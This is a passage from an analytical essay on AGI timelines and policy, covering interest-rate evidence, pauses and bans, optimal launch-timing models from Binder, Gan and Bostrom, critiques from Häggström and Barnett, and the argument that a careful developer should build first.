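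One less strange explanation is that good news about AI could make the government's debt safer by raising future tax revenue, so investors accept a lower yield. The pattern may also be less general than it looks. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the typical release of a model whose weights anyone can download. When it includes those releases, the overall effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

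Low interest rates are still some evidence that investors as a group don't expect explosive growth or extinction within a decade or two. But economists disagree about whether expecting either outcome would raise or lower rates, so the evidence is much weaker than the formula implies.

If AI raises interest rates, it will affect long-lived projects even in countries where it has little other effect. A benefit of €100 in thirty years is worth about €44 today at a real rate of 2.75%, but only €17 at 6%. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that European governments could have to pay higher rates because of AI-driven growth elsewhere, without the extra growth at home that would help them afford them. A finance ministry planning railways and pensions may therefore need a view on when AI will transform the American economy.

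### Which milestone sets the deadline

Interest rates could stay low even if most investors expected AGI by 2030, as long as they didn't expect it to cause explosive growth soon afterwards. The lead-time rule likewise depends on the date of the event that would make a project too late, and that event may not be AGI.

Even many sceptics' forecasts now leave less time for preparations that must be finished before human-level AI arrives. Toner (2025) reports in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that industry leaders and traditional sceptics now forecast its arrival in about three to twenty years. When a long timeline meant fifty years, someone who held one could reasonably postpone a fifteen-year programme of research and regulation. If a long timeline is fifteen years, that programme has to start now. Toner therefore argues that work on technical and policy safeguards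 should begin immediately, whichever forecast is right. However, her range leaves out many people's forecasts, including the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's conditional median of 2050.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra describes how people who agree on when AGI will arrive can disagree about how quickly it will transform the physical world. She suggests that many people who aren't worried about extinction expect AGI very soon but expect this transformation to take a very long time. To measure the disagreement, she proposes asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year after AI automates all their intellectual work.

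Suppose this happens in 2028. On what Cotra calls the fast view, AI improves itself for some months until it is far beyond human ability, then develops in weeks or even days technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also has to automate factories and chip production, so the same change takes several years. Many sceptics expect neither and think AI might only make research modestly faster or keep it from slowing down.

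These three views have different consequences for policy even though they share the 2028 date. Governments need an agreement before 2028 if a six-month lead in AI gives a country weapons centuries ahead of its rivals', but they can negotiate afterwards if the lead puts it only about six months ahead. An agreement that takes ten years to reach would come far too late on the fast view but might come in plenty of time on the sceptics' view. But a government that wants to reform unemployment insurance before AI can do most office work may have the same two years on all three views.

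Cotra adds that people with the shortest timelines are often predicting a milder kind of AGI, which makes the gap between AGI and superintelligence look longer than it would under a stricter definition. One person might expect mild AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2040, while another expects strict AGI in 2038 and superintelligence in 2040. Their AGI dates are 11 years apart, but they have the same deadline for work that has to be finished before superintelligence.

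## Decisions that change the date of arrival

Ruth and Olav can only predict when AGI will arrive, but governments and AI companies can also change the date by speeding up, pausing or banning research.

### Pauses and bans

The hazard rate falls temporarily under a pause and permanently under a lasting ban. Suppose AGI has a 95% chance of eventually arriving and, if it does, a constant hazard of 10% a year. In the table, the pause begins at the end of 2026 and stops all progress for ten years, after which research resumes where it left off. The ban has a 20% chance of lasting forever and otherwise ends after ten years.

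| Chance of AGI | No policy | Ten-year pause | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2036 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| by the end of 2046 | 82% | 60% | 48% |
| by the end of 2076 | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| at any time | 95% | 95% | 76% |

The pause delays every arrival date by ten years but doesn't change the total hazard, so advanced AI is as likely to arrive eventually as it was before. The ban raises the probability that it never arrives from 5% to 24%.

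A real pause might raise the never-share a little, because ten more years without AGI would give something else more time to end civilisation. At 0.07% a year, the rate that corresponds to Leslie's estimate, this lowers the chance that AGI ever arrives by less than one percentage point. The effect would be larger if the pause cancelled some of the hazard instead of postponing it, perhaps because investors lost interest permanently. If all of Ruth's hazard up to the end of 2032 disappeared, her never-share would double to 10%.

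A pause could also delay AGI by less time than the pause lasts. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends.

Some recent proposals explicitly call for a delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 because it thinks people can slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it. The news site Semafor reports that the plan involves a temporary pause on frontier research, agreed between the United States and China. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, so they may be asking for a very long pause.

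A ban on AGI is hard to make permanent. If a ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it will probably collapse within 35 years and is certain to collapse eventually, so it only postpones AGI. A ban raises the chance that AGI never arrives only if its yearly chance of collapse falls towards zero quickly enough. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a forum post, puts the chance of holding AGI off indefinitely between 1% and 10%, assuming that AGI is not very difficult to build and that civilisation survives for at least a few decades.

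A pause might also become permanent by accident, because each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water every time. He thinks an accidental permanent pause is least likely when a leading company pauses on its own, because that pause ends once a competitor catches up. He thinks it is more likely under a tightly enforced international agreement, which would leave nowhere for development to continue.

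### How long is it worth waiting?

People who want superintelligence may still want to delay it so that researchers can make it safer. But waiting has its own dangers, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which a safe superintelligence might prevent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the safety gained by waiting with these dangers.

Let m be the background risk, which is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. Let p be the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity if people launch it now, and suppose that safety research makes p fall at a rate r. Waiting for a short time dt lowers the launch risk by rp dt. It also adds a chance m dt of some other disaster, which makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded, and the probability of that is 1 − p. So waiting is worthwhile as long as rp is greater than m(1 − p),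 and the best time to launch is when

p = m / (m + r)

With a background risk of 1% a year and a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls at 20% a year, the threshold is 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. The launch risk takes about 12 years to fall that far.

| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Launch risk by then | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 18% | 78% |
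| 12 | 89% | 5% | 85% |
| 30 | 74% | 0.1% | 74% |

The best wait depends heavily on how fast safety research progresses. If the launch risk falls at 100% a year, the best wait is four years. At 5% a year, it is 22 years. At 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because the risk falls too slowly to justify the danger of waiting.

Binder also considers a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year. The threshold is then about 1%, and reaching it from 50% takes about 38 years. But a government that cared only about itself and faced a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would accept a launch risk of about 9%. Binder therefore worries that publishing a safety technique could make superintelligence safe enough for such a government to launch but still too dangerous for humanity.

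In this model, as long as the background risk stays above some fixed level, people should always launch superintelligence eventually, however dangerous it is, because something else is certain to destroy them if they never do. As with a constant hazard of AGI, the certainty comes from assuming that the yearly risk never falls towards zero.

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on that speed, using figures based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. A regulator wants to keep the risk to roughly 1% a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year, so the whole transition can take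 at most 30 months.

To keep the risk that low, researchers must cut the final model's danger by a factor of about 57, which means halving it nearly six times. If a company spends all its computing power on safety, each halving takes about three months, so the research needs at least 17 of the 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both of the regulator's aims.

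Gan also points out that a pause stops companies from training stronger models with unknown properties, but their existing models can still cause harm. A pause that begins when those models are already very dangerous therefore has a higher background risk than one that begins earlier.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom applies similar mathematics to the interests of people alive today. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

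He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

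(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure applies only if people have to choose between now and never. If they can wait, the acceptable risk is much lower. The background risk in this version is the ordinary risk of dying, about 2.5% a year for someone with 40 years left. If safety research reduces the launch risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a threshold of about 19%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes tables of the best delay under different assumptions. These are some of the results for a launch risk that starts at 50%:

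| Yearly fall in launch risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, and life is twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | 29.1 years | launch at once |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference when safety research is slow. Without discounting, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40 years. At a 3% discount rate, the longer life is worth less than twice as much, because most of its extra years are far away. People then have less to gain from an early launch and almost as much to lose. If life would also be much better after the launch, discounting can instead favor an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

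Bostrom points out that old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. If the launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, his formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 left.

He then distinguishes the time before AGI exists from the time between its completion and its full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the launch risk, initially 50%, falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls by 70% a year for a few months, by 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before deployment is then 1.3 years. If people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, they should build it immediately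 and still pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The plan works only if someone can pause at the end. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which company is ahead, and that the leader's advantage is only a few months. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A pause of 1.3 years is longer than any of these periods, so it would probably require an agreement. A fast race to AGI might make that agreement harder to reach.

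### Counting future generations

People who count future generations should use the chance of extinction as the background risk, rather than the chance of individual death. With Binder's figure of 0.1% a year, and a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they should wait about 38 years before launching, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's calculation. About 170,000 people die every day, so more than two billion would die during the longer wait. Launching after 9.4 years would carry a 19% chance of extinction. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

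In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for publishing the calculation for existing people first, because the other calculation may come too late to matter. He also thinks the paper misrepresents existing people, many of whom care about what happens after their deaths. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a good chance of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes the risk, a condition Bostrom's paper does not discuss.

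In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he was presenting this as one element of a more complicated ethics, not as his overall view. The paper also warns that its models don't by themselves support any particular policy. These are fair replies to the charge that he ignores future people, but he leaves out the qualifications in his most memorable comparison, which likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A surgical patient normally consents and risks only their own life, whereas a launch would risk the lives of everyone, including people who would rather wait.

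Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends the focus on people alive today. He expects faster AI progress to bring billions of them better medicine and greater prosperity, and observes that outside debates about AI, people almost never consider effects over billions of years. That reasonably describes how people make most decisions, but a decision to accelerate AI is one of the few that could end humanity.

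### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

A company that considers superintelligence dangerous may build it anyway because it expects that someone less careful will if it doesn't. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives part of this reasoning. The company might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but it writes that people must "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate". It argues that the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. On this argument, an organisation that puts safety first has to work at the frontier. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach says this strategy assumes that powerful AI will arrive whether or not such organisations reach the frontier.

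As an argument for building first, the reasoning is:

1. Someone will build advanced AI eventually.
2. The world will be safer if a careful developer builds it before a careless one does.
3. So a careful developer should build it as soon as possible.

The conclusion also requires that a careless developer would build something comparable soon after the careful one stopped. Suppose a careful developer could launch now with a 10% risk of catastrophe, while a rival's launch would have a 20% risk today, falling at 20% a year as safety research continues. The eventual claim is true whether the rival is six months or five years behind. At six months, the rival's launch will have an 18% risk, so the careful developer would make things worse by stopping. At five years, the risk will be about 7%, so stopping would make the world safer.

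There is good evidence that the delay would be short, because rivals are close behind the leaders. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 the company had begun to release Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. A company that stops may also lose its engineers and investors to competitors. If safety research requires frontier models, it could slow down when the most careful company leaves.

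If one developer stops, AGI could be delayed by more than a short time when there are few other developers. Suppose each developer has the same independent chance of building AGI in any given year, and the median wait is five years. If one developer out of ten stops, the median rises only to 5.6 years, but if one out of two stops, it rises to ten. Borretti counts effectively two companies at the frontier. The estimate that a rival would need a year also covers only reaching the point where the leader stopped, which is easier than leading because the leader has already shown what works. After that, the rival would have to make the next discoveries itself.

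A careful AI company may also speed up its rivals. Anthropic acknowledged that AI progress could trigger competitive races, and said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. In his notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak objects that it never discusses the enormous incentives everyone involved will have to accelerate, or how Anthropic's actions will affect other labs.

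For a single company, the premise seems plausible over months and doubtful over five years or more. It is weaker still as an argument against rules that apply to every company, because a pause by all of them would remove most of the hazard even if one company's withdrawal achieved very little. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* discusses an open letter in which employees of AI companies ask governments to "pace" frontier development. An employee can consistently sign that letter and think their own company shouldn't stop alone.

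### When a belief helps to make itself true

A developer that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to continue too. Suppose each of two developers considers itself the careful one in the example above. If it continues, it expects to launch first with a 10% risk. If it stops and its rival continues, the risk is 18%. If both stop for five years while safety research continues, its own risk at launch falls to about 4%.

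With these numbers, a developer should stop only if it thinks its rival is less than about 44% likely to continue. If each thinks the other is 60% likely to continue, both will continue. If each puts the chance at 20%, both will stop. In both cases, their predictions will turn out to be right.

The decision whether to delay AGI depends on what people believe a rival will do over the next few years. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in the next two centuries can still think a rival would join a five-year pause. The AI Futures Project, for example, thinks superintelligence can't be prevented but still proposes delaying it. But people who hear that AGI is "inevitable" may conclude that nobody will ever agree to stop, and so not try to reach an agreement. Chalmers heard similar reasoning at West Point.

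Belief can also bring AGI closer, because investors who expect it soon will pay for the chips and researchers needed to build it. Their confidence will make no difference if people are incapable of building AGI, and doubts among a few groups would hardly matter if thousands could afford to build it. The effect should be strongest when AGI is feasible but so expensive that only a few organisations can try.

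A forecast can also affect when superintelligence arrives. If a warning that it will arrive early leads governments to adopt a plan to delay it until 2040, the early date will be wrong because they acted on the warning. The warning could also have the opposite effect, since Bostrom notes that a campaign for a pause may draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between countries. A government deciding whether to pause AI therefore needs separate forecasts for pausing and not pausing, because a single date that averages over what it might do doesn't show how much difference a pause would make.
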